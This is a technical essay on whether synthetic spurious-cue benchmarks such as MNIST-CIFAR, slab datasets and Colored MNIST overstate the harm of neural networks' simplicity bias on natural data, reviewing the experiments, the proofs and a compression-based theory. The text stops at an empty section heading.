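# Do synthetic spurious-cue benchmarks overstate the harm of simplicity bias on natural data?

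## The claim in dispute and the terms it uses

Simplicity bias is the tendency of neural networks trained by gradient descent to rely on features that a simple function can exploit. Gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts a network's weights in small steps, each meant to lower the error on the training examples. An influential warning about the bias comes from *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020), which used an artificial dataset. Each image placed a handwritten digit from MNIST above a photograph from CIFAR-10. Every image in one class combined a zero with a car, and every image in the other combined a one with a truck, so a network could tell the classes apart by either half. The networks used only the digit. Their accuracy fell to chance when the researchers shuffled the digits and stayed the same when the researchers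 shuffled the photographs.

Ordinary photographs lack the pasted-on digits of synthetic benchmarks, but they contain easy cues of their own, such as the grass under a cow. The worry is that networks trained on these photographs will fail in the same way, and as badly, as networks trained on the benchmarks. Shah and colleagues only conjectured that their results hold more widely. Researchers still disagree about whether that extension is justified, partly because they use the key terms differently.

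### Features, simple and spurious

A feature is any property of an input from which a model could predict the label. Shah and colleagues give the example of telling white swans from bears. The colour feature sorts most pictures correctly but fails on polar bears. The shape feature would sort nearly all of them correctly, but a network needs a more complicated rule to extract it from the pixels.

Researchers agree less on how to measure "complicated". Shah and colleagues count the straight pieces needed to form the boundary between two classes. Their simplest feature needs one piece, and the complex ones need several. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) count the bits needed to write down the rule. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) measure how much a network's output goes up and down along straight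 paths between training examples, and treat a steadier output as simpler.

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictiveness, meaning how well it predicts the training labels on its own, from its availability, meaning how easily a network can extract and use it. A background that fills most of a photograph is highly available, even if it predicts the label less well than the small animal in front of it. Simplicity and size in the image both make a feature more available.

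Researchers usually illustrate core and spurious features with a classifier that separates water birds from land birds. A core feature, such as the shape of a duck's bill, keeps its relation to the label in every setting where people intend to use the model. A spurious feature predicts the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. Water in the background is spurious because a model that relies on it can misclassify a duck photographed on a lawn. A planted cue, like the digit above the truck, is a spurious feature that researchers add to a dataset with a correlation they choose.

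Statisticians use "spurious" differently, for any correlation that is not causal. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, illustrate how much the two meanings can differ with the tides. The range of the tide and the brightness of the night both follow the phase of the moon. Neither causes the other, yet brightness would predict the tide fairly well. Very few of the 65 machine-learning papers they examined relied on a causal definition. Researchers called a correlation spurious because it had nothing to do with the task, failed on new data, would not be used by a person, or did social harm. For a claim about lost accuracy, the relevant meaning is failure on new data.

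The data alone cannot settle which feature is spurious. *Learning an Invertible Output Mapping Can Mitigate Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2022) makes this point about stacked images, where nothing marks one half as important and the other as a distraction. Its natural parallel is a training set of white swans and black bears, where somebody has to decide whether the task is to recognise animals or colours. For the stacked images, the researchers decided by shuffling the digits and treating the result as a failure.

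### Familiar data, unfamiliar data and ordinary training

Shuffling the digits is an extreme case of distribution shift, which is a difference between the data a model is trained on and the data it is later tested or used on. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori et al., 2021) studies milder and more natural cases: wildlife cameras whose angle, lighting and background vary from site to site, hospitals that stain tissue samples differently, and satellite pictures from later years. Data from the training distribution, such as further pictures from the same wildlife cameras, are in-distribution (ID). Data from a different distribution, such as pictures from a camera at a new site, are out-of-distribution (OOD).

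Ordinary training has no safeguard against spurious features. Its technical name is empirical risk minimization (ERM), and it looks for the weights that make the average loss over the $n$ training examples as small as possible:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $f(x_i)$ is the model's prediction for the $i$-th input, $y_i$ is the correct label, and $\ell$ is a penalty for error. The average does not depend on why a prediction was right. If 95 of every 100 water birds in the training set appear over water, a model that uses only the background is still scored as correct on those 95. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) conclude in their survey *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* that ERM will favour a spurious attribute over the core one when the spurious attribute tracks the label closely and is easier to learn.

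### From planted cues to natural data in four premises

The argument that natural data will show the same harm as the stacked images rests on four premises.

1. When several features predict the label, networks rely on the simpler one.
2. In natural data, the simpler features are the spurious ones.
3. Those simple, spurious features predict the training labels about as well as the core features do.
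4. The data that the model meets later break the correlation between those features and the label.

The researchers made premises 2, 3 and 4 true of the stacked images by choosing a simple digit as the cue, tying it to the label without exception, and then shuffling it. The experiment could therefore test only premise 1. Nobody has arranged the other three conditions in natural data, so each needs its own evidence, and the predicted harm disappears or shrinks if any of them fails.

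If networks had no preference for simple features and relied equally on the digit and the photograph, shuffling the digits would spoil only half of the evidence. Accuracy might well drop, but there would be no reason to expect it to fall to chance.

A preference for simple features also does no harm when the simple feature is the right one. Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Distribution Shift*, illustrate this with a classifier for odd and even digits. In one training set, every odd digit appears with a white patch. A network will learn to use the patch and do badly on test images where the patch no longer goes with odd digits. In another, every even digit has a composite number in the corner and every odd digit has a prime. This cue is just as spurious, but telling primes from composites is harder than recognising the digit, so the network ignores the cue and its accuracy does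 not suffer. Marty and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from a theory of data compression. They argue that simplicity bias can lead a network to learn a crude shortcut, but can also prevent it from learning complex cues that hold only in the places where the training data came from.

Premise 2 nevertheless gets less scrutiny than it deserves. Shah and colleagues present it as a hypothesis. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) observe in *Complexity Matters* that existing research often posits it. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026), a paper on how the choice of training algorithm affects simplicity bias, goes further and describes spurious features as "simpler" from the outset. Such a definition makes premise 2 true of every feature it covers, but leaves open how many of the features that fail on new data are simple enough to meet it.

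A cue's predictiveness matters because ERM adds up errors across the training examples. If a cue is always right, a network that uses it alone can bring the training loss close to zero, leaving gradient descent little to correct. If the cue is wrong on five examples in a hundred, those five keep the loss up until the network either learns something else or memorises them. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) reports that networks trained on stacked images learned the core feature well once the cue's correlation with the label fell from perfect to 99% or 95%. But Hermann and colleagues found that networks can prefer a highly available feature even when it predicts the labels less well than the core feature does. The threshold therefore varies, and "about as well" in premise 3 must allow a larger gap in predictiveness when the cue is very easy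 to use.

Relying on a spurious cue does not lower accuracy while the cue's correlation with the label lasts. If a model separates cows from camels only by whether the ground is green or sandy, its accuracy is the share of photographs in which the ground matches the animal. If that share is 95% in training and 93% in later data, the model loses two points. If the share drops to 50%, the model does no better than a coin toss, and if every cow stands on sand and every camel on grass, it gets every photograph wrong. The model is identical in all these cases, so knowing that it relies on the background is not enough to predict how much accuracy it will lose.

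The harm requires all four premises to hold at once, so doubts about them compound. If each premise held independently for 80% of natural datasets, all four would hold for only about 41% ($0.8^4 \approx 0.41$). That figure is only an illustration, because the premises are probably not independent. If every camel in a dataset comes from the same desert, for example, the background is both simple and almost perfectly predictive, and a model trained on that dataset is likely to be used later on images with other backgrounds. The true share could therefore be a good deal higher.

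### Three meanings of "overstate"

A benchmark is a shared dataset with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models or training methods. The claim that planted-cue benchmarks overstate the harm of simplicity bias can be about how often harm occurs, how large it is, or which remedies work.

Frequency is the share of natural tasks in which all four premises hold. A planted-cue dataset cannot be used to estimate this share, because its builders made the premises hold by design. Treating such datasets as typical would overstate the frequency if most natural tasks lack a simple, predictive and breakable cue.

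The size of the harm depends on the metric. Suppose that 5% of test photographs show an animal against a background atypical of its class, and that a model misclassifies all of these photographs and no others. Its average accuracy is 95%, but its worst-group accuracy, meaning its accuracy on the combination of label and spurious feature where it does worst, is zero. Two people can therefore agree on what the model predicts for every photograph and still disagree about whether the harm is serious, because one quotes average accuracy and the other quotes worst-group accuracy.

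Harm can also be both rare and severe. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a collection of chest images in which patients with a collapsed lung often had a chest tube, which doctors insert after diagnosis. A model that relied on the tube could miss the patients who still needed a diagnosis. For a hospital using that model, the danger would be the same even if most datasets contained no such cue.

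Researchers also use planted cues to rank training methods meant to reduce reliance on spurious features. A method may rank first because it suits something peculiar to the benchmark. Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Debiasing*, traced the success of existing methods to high bias prevalence, meaning that most or all training examples carry a feature strongly tied to one label, and found that the methods failed without it. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared methods for coping with new kinds of data on seven datasets and found that carefully implemented ERM performed about as well as the best of them. A benchmark can exaggerate the value of a remedy without exaggerating the harm of the bias, and weak biases that nobody knows how to remove could be the worse problem in practice.

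### What each side holds

Planted cues are useful mainly because they give researchers control. In a natural photograph, colour, texture, background and shape tend to vary together, so it is hard to tell which of them a network used. Shah and colleagues built their datasets to separate such features, and argued that extreme simplicity bias was a possible explanation for why networks that score very well on standard tests fail after seemingly harmless changes in the data. Chance-level accuracy on shuffled digits shows what this bias can do under conditions that fully favour it, but is a poor predictor of its effect on any particular set of photographs.

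Critics mostly accept that networks take shortcuts, but they dispute whether synthetic benchmarks reflect the conditions in natural data. Kuang and colleagues compared benchmarks with real datasets and found that real biases were weaker and affected fewer examples, though they noted with some surprise that models learn even these weak biases. *Spawrious* (2023) calls Colored MNIST, a benchmark in which a digit's colour serves as the cue, over-simplistic and unlike the complicated backgrounds of real images. Teney and colleagues take neither side, having found simplicity bias close to optimal for ordinary image classification but harmful for shortcut learning, tabular data and tasks where the model must predict a number.

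The two sides disagree most clearly about accuracy on the line, the pattern in which models with higher in-distribution (ID) accuracy also tend to have higher out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy. Miller and colleagues documented it for many natural shifts, with some exceptions, and a common interpretation is that harmful spurious correlations must be rare in practice. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) respond in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* that the average hides large groups of examples on which higher ID accuracy goes with lower OOD accuracy. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that most of the benchmarks contain no shift that would make relying on a spurious correlation harmful. If they are right, good results on those benchmarks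 are weak evidence about how often correlations break in real use. Similarly, a dataset selected because its correlation breaks shows that the harm can happen, but not how often it does.

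## What planted-cue datasets show about simplicity bias

To test whether networks rely on the simpler of several predictive features, researchers need features whose simplicity they can measure. They can rarely do this with photographs, so Shah and colleagues began with synthetic datasets in which each example is a list of 50 numbers, or coordinates. Each coordinate is a feature that divides the two classes in its own way.

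### Features with a countable complexity

In a linear coordinate, positive examples lie between 0.1 and 1 and negative ones between −1 and −0.1, so a single cut at zero separates them. In a k-slab coordinate, the two classes alternate along k bands. With three slabs, one class is in the middle and the other is at both ends, so separating them takes two cuts. Five slabs take four cuts, and seven take six. Shah and colleagues measure a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to reach the best accuracy the feature allows.

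One of their datasets combines a single linear coordinate with 49 five-slab coordinates. Any one of the 50 is enough to classify every example correctly. Fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks all relied only on the linear coordinate. Fully connected networks did the same with 249 slab coordinates. Networks were able to learn the slabs, since they reached 100% accuracy on them once the researchers removed the linear coordinate.

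Another dataset places one five-slab coordinate among 49 seven-slab ones. Networks trained on it relied entirely on the five-slab coordinate, the same kind of feature they had not used when a linear one was available. Whether networks use a feature therefore depends on how simple it is relative to the other predictive features, not on a fixed limit of complexity.

### Digits stacked on photographs

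MNIST-CIFAR is the image version of this design. Each image stacks a handwritten zero above a photograph of a car, or a one above a truck, and the dataset has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. The digit corresponds to the linear coordinate and the photograph to the slabs, but only by analogy, because it is hard to count the straight pieces a decision boundary needs to separate cars from trucks.

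Shah and colleagues measured reliance on each half with what they call randomized accuracy. They trained a network in the ordinary way, then took each test image and replaced its digit with the digit from another test image drawn at random. The photograph and the label stayed the same. After this exchange the digit is as likely to be a zero as a one, whatever the label, so a network that uses only the digit should be right half the time. In symbols, if $S$ is the part of the input that the researchers exchange and $S^c$ is the rest,

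$$\text{randomized accuracy} = \Pr\big[f(\bar{x}_S,\; x_{S^c}) = y\big],$$

where $x_{S^c}$ and $y$ come from one example and $\bar{x}_S$ comes from another.

They then kept the digits and exchanged the photographs. A fall to 50% after the digits change shows that the network depends on them, but it might still be combining them with something in the photograph. Only an unchanged score after the photographs change rules that out.

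Four standard image networks passed both halves of the test for total reliance on the digit, even though one of them, GoogLeNet, reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone. Changing the photographs also barely affected the networks' raw output scores, so a network was about as confident about a zero above a truck as about a zero above a car. Other pairs of digits and other photographs, such as airplanes and ships, gave the same result.

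Recent work has reproduced this reliance on the digits. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) reports about 48% accuracy with the digits randomized and about 99.9% with the photographs randomized. In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) used a harsher test, swapping the zeros and ones. A small network's error rate rose to nearly 100%, while swapping the cars and trucks had no effect.

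An experiment by Murali and colleagues helps check whether the digit wins because it is simpler or for some other reason, such as its clean black background. For each of three core features, they kept the core half of a stacked image the same and paired it with a spurious half that was either easier or harder than the core half. They ranked difficulty by how deep in a network the prediction settles. From easiest to hardest, the order was a white patch, MNIST digits, clothing and CIFAR-10 photographs. When they then blanked out the spurious half, accuracy stayed above 98% if that half had been harder than the core half and dropped to about 50% if it had been easier. Which half a network uses therefore depends on their relative difficulty, as it did with the slabs.

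Here, a network "ignores" a feature if its output doesn't depend on it. The network may still contain some information about the photograph. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* found that when the digit is a slightly imperfect cue, researchers can recover this information by retraining only the last layer.

### A less predictive feature can still win

In the experiments so far, the simple feature predicted the label perfectly, so relying on it didn't reduce a network's accuracy until the experimenters shuffled it. Shah and colleagues then made the linear coordinate unreliable by scattering 10% of its values in the gap between the classes, where a value carries no information about the label. A network using this coordinate alone could now reach at most 95% accuracy. The other 49 coordinates, all seven-slab, still predicted the label perfectly.

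The networks kept relying on the noisy coordinate. They scored about 94% to 95% on new examples from the same distribution, but about 50% when the researchers shuffled that coordinate. These were the best results from a search over 180 combinations of training settings for each network.

Their training accuracy was higher, between 98.4% and 99.9%. A network using only the noisy coordinate should not have exceeded 95%, so the networks must have memorised many of the ambiguous examples instead of learning a slab rule that would have covered all of them. This result matters to the wider dispute because the harm appears without any distribution shift. The harm is five points of accuracy, much smaller than the collapse in the shuffled images.

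It is unclear how far this result carries over. Networks still learned the photographs when the digit was right 95% of the time, so a seven-slab rule may just be unusually hard to learn. There are signs of something similar in transformers, the architecture behind most language models. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) builds on earlier work with sparse Boolean functions, which depend on only a few of the input bits. One example is parity, which depends on whether the number of ones among those bits is odd or even. The earlier work found that transformers' simplicity bias is so extreme that researchers can construct noisy datasets from which transformers fail to learn.

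### Attempts to remove the preference

An ensemble averages the predictions of several separately trained networks, which helps if the networks make different mistakes. Shah and colleagues tried this on a noisier version of the last dataset, in which the linear coordinate allowed only 75% accuracy. Ensembles of three, five and ten networks all stayed at 75% because every network had learned the same noisy coordinate and got the same examples wrong.

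Ensembles did help when no feature was simpler than the others. On a dataset of only five-slab coordinates, with too few examples to learn them well, single networks again scored about 75%. But different networks had learned different coordinates, and averaging ten networks added roughly 20 points. Shah and colleagues suggest that ensembles help in practice by combining several simple, noisy cues such as colour and texture, rather than by learning complex ones such as shape. This is plausible, though the slab experiments contain no colours or shapes.

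Adversarial training trains a network on inputs that have been altered slightly to cause errors. On MNIST-CIFAR, it raised accuracy on attacked images from almost zero to between 98% and 99%. The networks became much better at recognising digits under attack, but they still did not use the photographs, so the training did not help with images that paired a photograph with the wrong digit.

Changing the training algorithm, the random starting weights or the usual penalties against overfitting did not help on the slab datasets either. Yunis found that Muon, a newer training algorithm that gives more weight to less prominent features, also failed on MNIST-CIFAR. Yunis did force a network to use the photographs by training one network, recording the strongest directions in its weight matrices, and then training a new one that could not use those directions. After enough rounds of this, swapping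 cars and trucks caused errors on more than 60% of images.

Shah and colleagues found a partial exception when they started some networks from weights that already solved the task with seven-slab features, then trained them on data that also contained a linear coordinate. Networks that started close enough to the slab solution kept using the slabs to some extent, though they also came to use the linear coordinate. Most of the experiments above started from random weights, whereas people who build image classifiers today often start from a network already trained on a large and varied set of images.

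In *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021) extended the stacked images to collages of four blocks. Each collage contains a handwritten digit from MNIST, a house number from SVHN, a piece of clothing from Fashion-MNIST and a photograph from CIFAR-10. All four blocks correlate with the label in the training data. In each of the four test sets, one block still correlates with the label and the other three are randomized.

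They trained 32 networks from different random starts and picked the best one for each test set. The best scores were 99.7% on the digits and between 50.0% and 51.2% on the other blocks. Dropout, a technique that switches off random units during training, lifted the other blocks only to between 53% and 55%. The researchers then trained the networks together with a penalty that applied whenever two of them responded to the same changes in the input. With 96 networks, the best ones reached 84.7% on house numbers, 71.7% on clothing and 61.7% on photographs. (The gains on more natural images were much smaller.)

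The collages also show that image-based tests can confound simplicity with achievable accuracy. Each of the four blocks predicts the label perfectly in principle, but when Teney and colleagues trained the same kind of network on one informative block at a time, it reached 99.7% accuracy on digits, 89.7% on house numbers, 77.4% on clothing and 68.7% on photographs. The digit was both the simplest feature and the one that gave the network the highest accuracy, so selecting features for accuracy alone would also have favoured it. MNIST-CIFAR has a milder form of this problem, since networks could reach 95.4% using the photographs and nearly 100% using the digits. The slab datasets avoid it because networks could reach 100% on the slabs alone. They are less realistic than the image datasets but provide clearer evidence that simplicity itself matters.

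### Why gradient descent settles on the simple feature

Shah and colleagues also proved a version of their result for a network with one hidden layer. In their data, the label $y$ is +1 or −1, and the linear coordinate $x_1$ equals $y$. The three-slab coordinate $x_2$ is 0 when $y$ is −1 and randomly +1 or −1 when $y$ is +1. The other coordinates are noise.

Each training example pushes each weight up or down a little, and gradient descent adds up these pushes. All examples push each weight on $x_1$ in the same direction, because $x_1$ always has the sign of the label. Negative examples don't push the weights on $x_2$, because their $x_2$ is zero. Positive examples with $x_2 = +1$ push these weights one way and those with $x_2 = -1$ push them the other way, so the pushes nearly cancel and the weights stay close to their tiny starting values.

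Meanwhile, the network's score for the correct answer grows by about $\eta/4$ per step, where $\eta$ is the step size. The proof uses a loss that drops to zero when this score reaches 1, so learning stops after about $4/\eta$ steps. By then, the weights on the linear coordinate exceed those on the slab coordinate by a factor of roughly $\sqrt{d}$ or more, where $d$ is the number of coordinates. The slab weights stay smaller because they grow slowly at first and the linear feature removes the error before they grow much.

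That explanation leaves open whether the complex feature would catch up if training went on. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, studied the end point instead. Their theorem covers a broad family of datasets with three properties:

- Among examples with the same label, the features vary independently of one another.
- Exactly one feature separates the classes with a single straight cut.
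- At least one other feature also separates them perfectly, but needs a more complicated boundary.

If training an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer converges, the resulting network provably depends only on the linear feature. Half of its units respond to that feature in one direction and half in the other. This holds no matter how many complex features the data also contains.

The proof relies on an earlier theorem that, for a fixed total size of the weights, such training makes the network's lowest score for a correct answer as high as possible. Under the conditions of the theorem, moving any weight from the linear feature to a complex one would lower that score. This holds when the starting weights let the network learn new features as it trains. For the other standard case, in which the weights hardly move, Morwani and colleagues proved a similar result on one much narrower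 dataset.

The conditions are demanding because the linear feature must separate the classes perfectly and by a wide enough gap. The paper leaves deeper networks as an open problem. Independent features are easy to arrange in stacked images, where the image of a zero is chosen without regard to the image of a car. They are less likely in a photograph, where lighting, distance and background affect many features at once.

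Morwani and colleagues also tested the prediction by training a one-hidden-layer network on top of a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. On MNIST-CIFAR, a single direction in the ResNet's 2,048 features mostly determined the network's answer. When they combined that direction from one image with everything else from another, accuracy on the first image's label fell only from 99.7% to 94.2%. Accuracy on the second image's label was 55.2%.

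They found similar results on a two-class task from Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet with no planted cue, where the corresponding figures were 93.1%, 89.9% and 49.5%. This is some evidence for premise 1 in natural photographs, even in a network that builds on earlier training. But the single direction could represent the object itself. The test measures how much of the input a network uses, not whether that part is spurious.

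### Colored MNIST

Colored MNIST, another widely used benchmark, provides little evidence for simplicity bias, though it appears to. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) introduced it along with a training method meant to find features that stay reliable across settings. The task is to tell low digits (0 to 4) from high ones (5 to 9). The researchers flipped 25% of the labels at random, so a digit's shape predicts its label correctly only 75% of the time. They then coloured each digit red or green to match the label after flipping, in 80% of cases in one training set and 90% in the other. In the test set, the colour matches the label in only 10% of cases.

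A network trained in the ordinary way reached 87.4% accuracy on the training sets and 17.1% on the test set. A network trained on the same digits in grey reached 73.0% on the test set.

When colour and shape disagree about an image, the most accurate rule for the training data is to follow colour every time, because even in the training set where colour is less reliable, it is right 80% of the time and shape only 75%. That rule would score 10% on the test set, so a perfect learner with no preference for simple features would do worse there than the real network did. The designers intended this, and note that any method that only minimizes training error will tend to exploit colour. Colored MNIST therefore shows what happens when the best cue in training reverses, which bears on premises 3 and 4, but it cannot separate a preference for simple features from a preference for accurate ones.

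### Design choices the datasets share

The table sets out how the main datasets differ in the strength of the cue and in what happens to it at test time.

| Dataset | How often the simple cue is right in training | Accuracy available without it | What the test does to the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slabs, clean linear coordinate | 100% | 100% | Shuffles it |
| Slabs, noisy linear coordinate | 95% | 100% | Leaves it alone, then shuffles it |
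| MNIST-CIFAR | 100% | About 95% | Shuffles it |
| Four-block collages | 100% | 69% to 90%, depending on the block | Shuffles it |
| Colored MNIST | 80% or 90% | 75% | Reverses it, so that it is right 10% of the time |

In every row, the cue appears in every training example and predicts the correct label in most or all of them. The network therefore never sees an image without the digit or colour, where it would have to learn from something else. Colored MNIST has the least reliable cue, but the dataset was also built with a weaker link between digit shape and label, so colour is still the better predictor.

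Researchers can also change one feature in these datasets and nothing else, by cutting a stacked image along a known line or recolouring a digit without changing its shape. Randomized accuracy depends on this separation. The separation also means that the simple cue is in the same place or colour channel every time, which probably makes it easier for a network to use than most simple cues in ordinary photographs.

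Finally, the tests break the correlation completely. *Freeze then Train* (2022) does this too with its own stacked images, where the digit predicts the label perfectly in the training data and not at all in the validation and test data. Shuffling is the right way to find out what a network has learned, because a milder change would leave the answer ambiguous. But the resulting 50% accuracy measures how much the network relies on the cue, not how accurate it would be in use.

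To support their conjecture about other data, Shah and colleagues argue that real data also contain features of varying simplicity and predictiveness, and that their networks fail in ways that resemble known failures in practice, such as overconfidence and sensitivity to small changes in the input. The resemblance makes simplicity bias a plausible cause of those failures but does not prove it, since a network can fail on unfamiliar photographs for other reasons, including blur, unusual angles or objects it has hardly seen before.

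## Why a simple feature need not be a spurious one

Premise 2 is that the simpler features in natural data are the spurious ones, but this doesn't follow from the definitions of "simple" and "spurious". It was true of the stacked images only because Shah and colleagues chose to treat the digit as spurious. If they had made the digit the real task and shuffled the photographs, the same networks would have looked robust.

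### Four kinds of feature

| Feature | Natural example | What simplicity bias does |
|---|---|---|
| Simple and core | Hair colour, when the task is to pick out blond people | Helps, because the network learns the right feature early |
| Simple and spurious | Water behind a water bird | Harms, because the network misjudges a duck on a lawn |
| Complex and core | The shape of the duck's bill | Harms, if a simpler spurious feature predicts the label nearly as well |
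| Complex and spurious | The look of one wildlife-camera site where most animals belong to one species | Protects, because the network would have to memorise the site |

The hair-colour example comes from CelebA, a large collection of celebrity photographs. *Freeze then Train* treats hair colour as the dataset's core feature and gender as its spurious one. A few patches of pixels are enough to identify hair colour, while recognising gender presumably takes some combination of face, hair length and clothing.

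A photograph contains many features, so the effect of simplicity bias depends on which of them compete. The stacked images imitate competition between a simple spurious feature, such as water, and a more complex core feature, such as bill shape. *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them* (2023) studied this kind of competition with an artificial dataset in which the complexity of the core feature's boundary could be varied. A model of fixed size relied more on the spurious feature as the core task became harder. When the core task was easy, the model did not rely on the spurious feature, even if the two features were strongly dependent.

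When both features are simple, chance has more influence on which one a network learns. Murali and colleagues used a white patch as the spurious feature and a handwritten digit as the core feature, both of which a network can recognise in its first few layers. When they blanked out the patch, accuracy averaged 69% over four runs, with a standard deviation of 20 points. They suggest that different random starting weights led the network to learn different features.

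How simple a feature is also depends on the network. In another example from Murali and colleagues, every even digit has a white patch in the bottom left corner and every odd digit has one in the bottom right. An ordinary fully connected network learns to use the patch's position. A network that cuts the image into pieces and ignores their order can't tell the two corners apart, so the patch doesn't harm it.

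*Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021) offers an explanation for the preference for simple cues that does not depend on whether a cue is core or spurious. More of the possible settings of a network's weights rely on a simple cue such as colour than on a complex one such as orientation, so training is more likely to end at a setting that relies on the simple cue. Colour has this advantage whether it is a core feature, as in sorting ripe tomatoes from unripe ones, or a spurious one, as in sorting cows from camels.

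Being simpler isn't always enough to win, though. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) derives a condition for when a network learns the spurious feature first. In that paper's simplified model, each feature has a strength $\beta$, and the condition is

$$\beta^{s}(2\alpha - 1) > \beta^{c},$$

where $s$ stands for spurious, $c$ for core, and $\alpha$ is the share of training examples in which the spurious feature agrees with the label. At 95% agreement, the spurious feature has to be about 1.1 times as strong as the core one. At 75%, it has to be twice as strong.

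### Weighing simplicity against accuracy

Marty and colleagues turn this trade-off into a theory that covers both simple spurious features and simple core ones. It uses the minimum description length principle, which treats learning as compression. Suppose two people have the same images, but only one has the labels and must send them to the other in as few bits as possible. The sender can first transmit a model that predicts labels from images, and then the information needed to correct its predictions. A label to which the model gave a probability of one half needs one bit, a label given one eighth needs three, and a label given a probability close to one needs almost none.

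A crude model is cheap to send but needs many corrections. Some corrections are unavoidable because the labels themselves contain noise, and these cost the same whichever model the sender picks. Leaving them out, the expected cost of using model $p$ on $N$ training examples is

$$\text{cost}(p) = L(p) + N \cdot \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^{*}_{x} \,\|\, p_{x})\big].$$

$L(p)$ is the number of bits needed to describe the model. The second term is $N$ times the average number of extra bits needed per label because the model's predictions $p_x$ differ from the true probabilities $p^{*}_x$. The sender describes the model only once, but the extra bits add up over all the examples. As the dataset grows, the choice that minimizes the total number of bits therefore shifts from simple models towards accurate ones.

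The theory's central assumption is that neural networks behave like this sender. Marty and colleagues compare three models that a network might end up with:

- The spurious model uses a simple cue, such as the texture of water in the background.
- The robust model uses only core features, such as feathers and claws.
- The Bayes-optimal model uses everything, including subtle signs of the environment an image came from, such as a particular camera site. It is the most accurate on the training distribution and can fail in a new environment.

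Their first scenario sets a simple spurious cue against complex core features. With little data, the spurious model gives the shortest total description. Once there are enough examples, the robust model gives a shorter one, because its greater accuracy shortens the total by more than the model's extra length adds. Their second scenario sets fairly simple core features against complex cues to the environment. The robust model gives the shortest total description until the dataset is so large that also learning the environments shortens it further.

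An example with invented numbers shows how the two scenarios relate. Suppose the spurious model takes 100 bits to describe, the robust model 1,000 and the Bayes-optimal model 20,000, and that they use 0.30, 0.05 and 0 excess bits per label, respectively.

| Training examples | Spurious model | Robust model | Bayes-optimal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | **400** | 1,050 | 20,000 |
| 10,000 | 3,100 | **1,500** | 20,000 |
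| 1,000,000 | 300,100 | 51,000 | **20,000** |

The spurious and robust models have equal totals when $100 + 0.30N = 1{,}000 + 0.05N$, which gives $N = 3{,}600$. The robust and Bayes-optimal models have equal totals when $1{,}000 + 0.05N = 20{,}000$, which gives $N = 380{,}000$. Between those two sizes, the robust model has the lowest total. Simplicity bias is harmful below 3,600 examples, where it favours the background, and helpful from there up to 380,000, where it keeps the network from learning the quirks of each site.

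That range of dataset sizes can also disappear. If the robust model took 18,000 bits to describe, its total description length would fall below the spurious model's only at 71,600 examples, and by then the Bayes-optimal model would already have a shorter total than either. The learner would switch directly from the spurious model to the Bayes-optimal one, which is also unreliable, at about 66,000 examples.

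The formula also fits the results with stacked images. A cue that is always right has an excess cost of zero, so a more complex core feature can never offset its extra length, however large the dataset is.

### A test on coloured digits with watermarks

Marty and colleagues built a variant of Colored MNIST to test the theory. Each image belongs to one of two environments. In the first, green goes with low digits and red with high ones, and in the second the colours are reversed. Some versions also have a watermark, a pattern of 32 black or white pixels down the right edge. Each environment has its own bank of random patterns, so a network can identify the environment only by memorising the patterns. The researchers could make this cue as complex as they liked by enlarging the banks.

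For the first scenario, they put three quarters of the images in one environment and left out the watermarks. Colour predicted the label 75% of the time, while the digit's shape predicted it perfectly. For the second, they used equal numbers from each environment, which made colour useless on its own. They also flipped 15% of the labels, which limited the digit's shape to 85% accuracy. A network that memorised the 50 watermarks in each bank could identify the environment and then use the colour to predict the label.

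To estimate how many bits each model takes to describe, they also trained networks on larger and larger datasets in which only one feature was informative, and added up the extra error each network made before it had fully learned the feature. A feature is simple on this measure if a network can learn it from few examples. This differs from counting the straight pieces in a boundary, and it makes the measure specific to one kind of network.

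The networks switched features at about the dataset sizes that the theory predicted. In the first scenario, they switched from colour to shape. In the second, they relied on shape most at intermediate dataset sizes and then switched to the watermarks. Making colour less reliable moved the first switch to smaller datasets, and adding watermark patterns moved the second to larger ones. Across all configurations, the correlation between predicted and observed switching points was 0.976.

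That fit is impressive, but the prediction uses the same networks' learning curves for each feature separately. The experiment therefore shows that how fast a network learns each feature alone, together with the feature's accuracy, predicts which one it will use when they compete. The switches were also more gradual than the theory predicted, because a network can use a bit of both features near the crossing point.

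Marty and colleagues acknowledge that their candidate models use entirely separate features, some of them perfectly predictive. Real tasks usually have several partly predictive features that interact, and a network may combine them without any one dominating. The experiments used small networks and simple images because estimating description lengths requires training a new network at every dataset size. Since the data are semi-synthetic, the results don't show whether simplicity bias helps or harms more often in natural data.

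Marty and colleagues suggest that a network pretrained on varied data needs fewer additional bits to describe the robust model, and so can adopt it with a smaller dataset. By the same reasoning, pretraining might also reduce the bits needed to describe complex cues to the environment, in which case the second switch would also happen with less data.

### When the core feature is easy too

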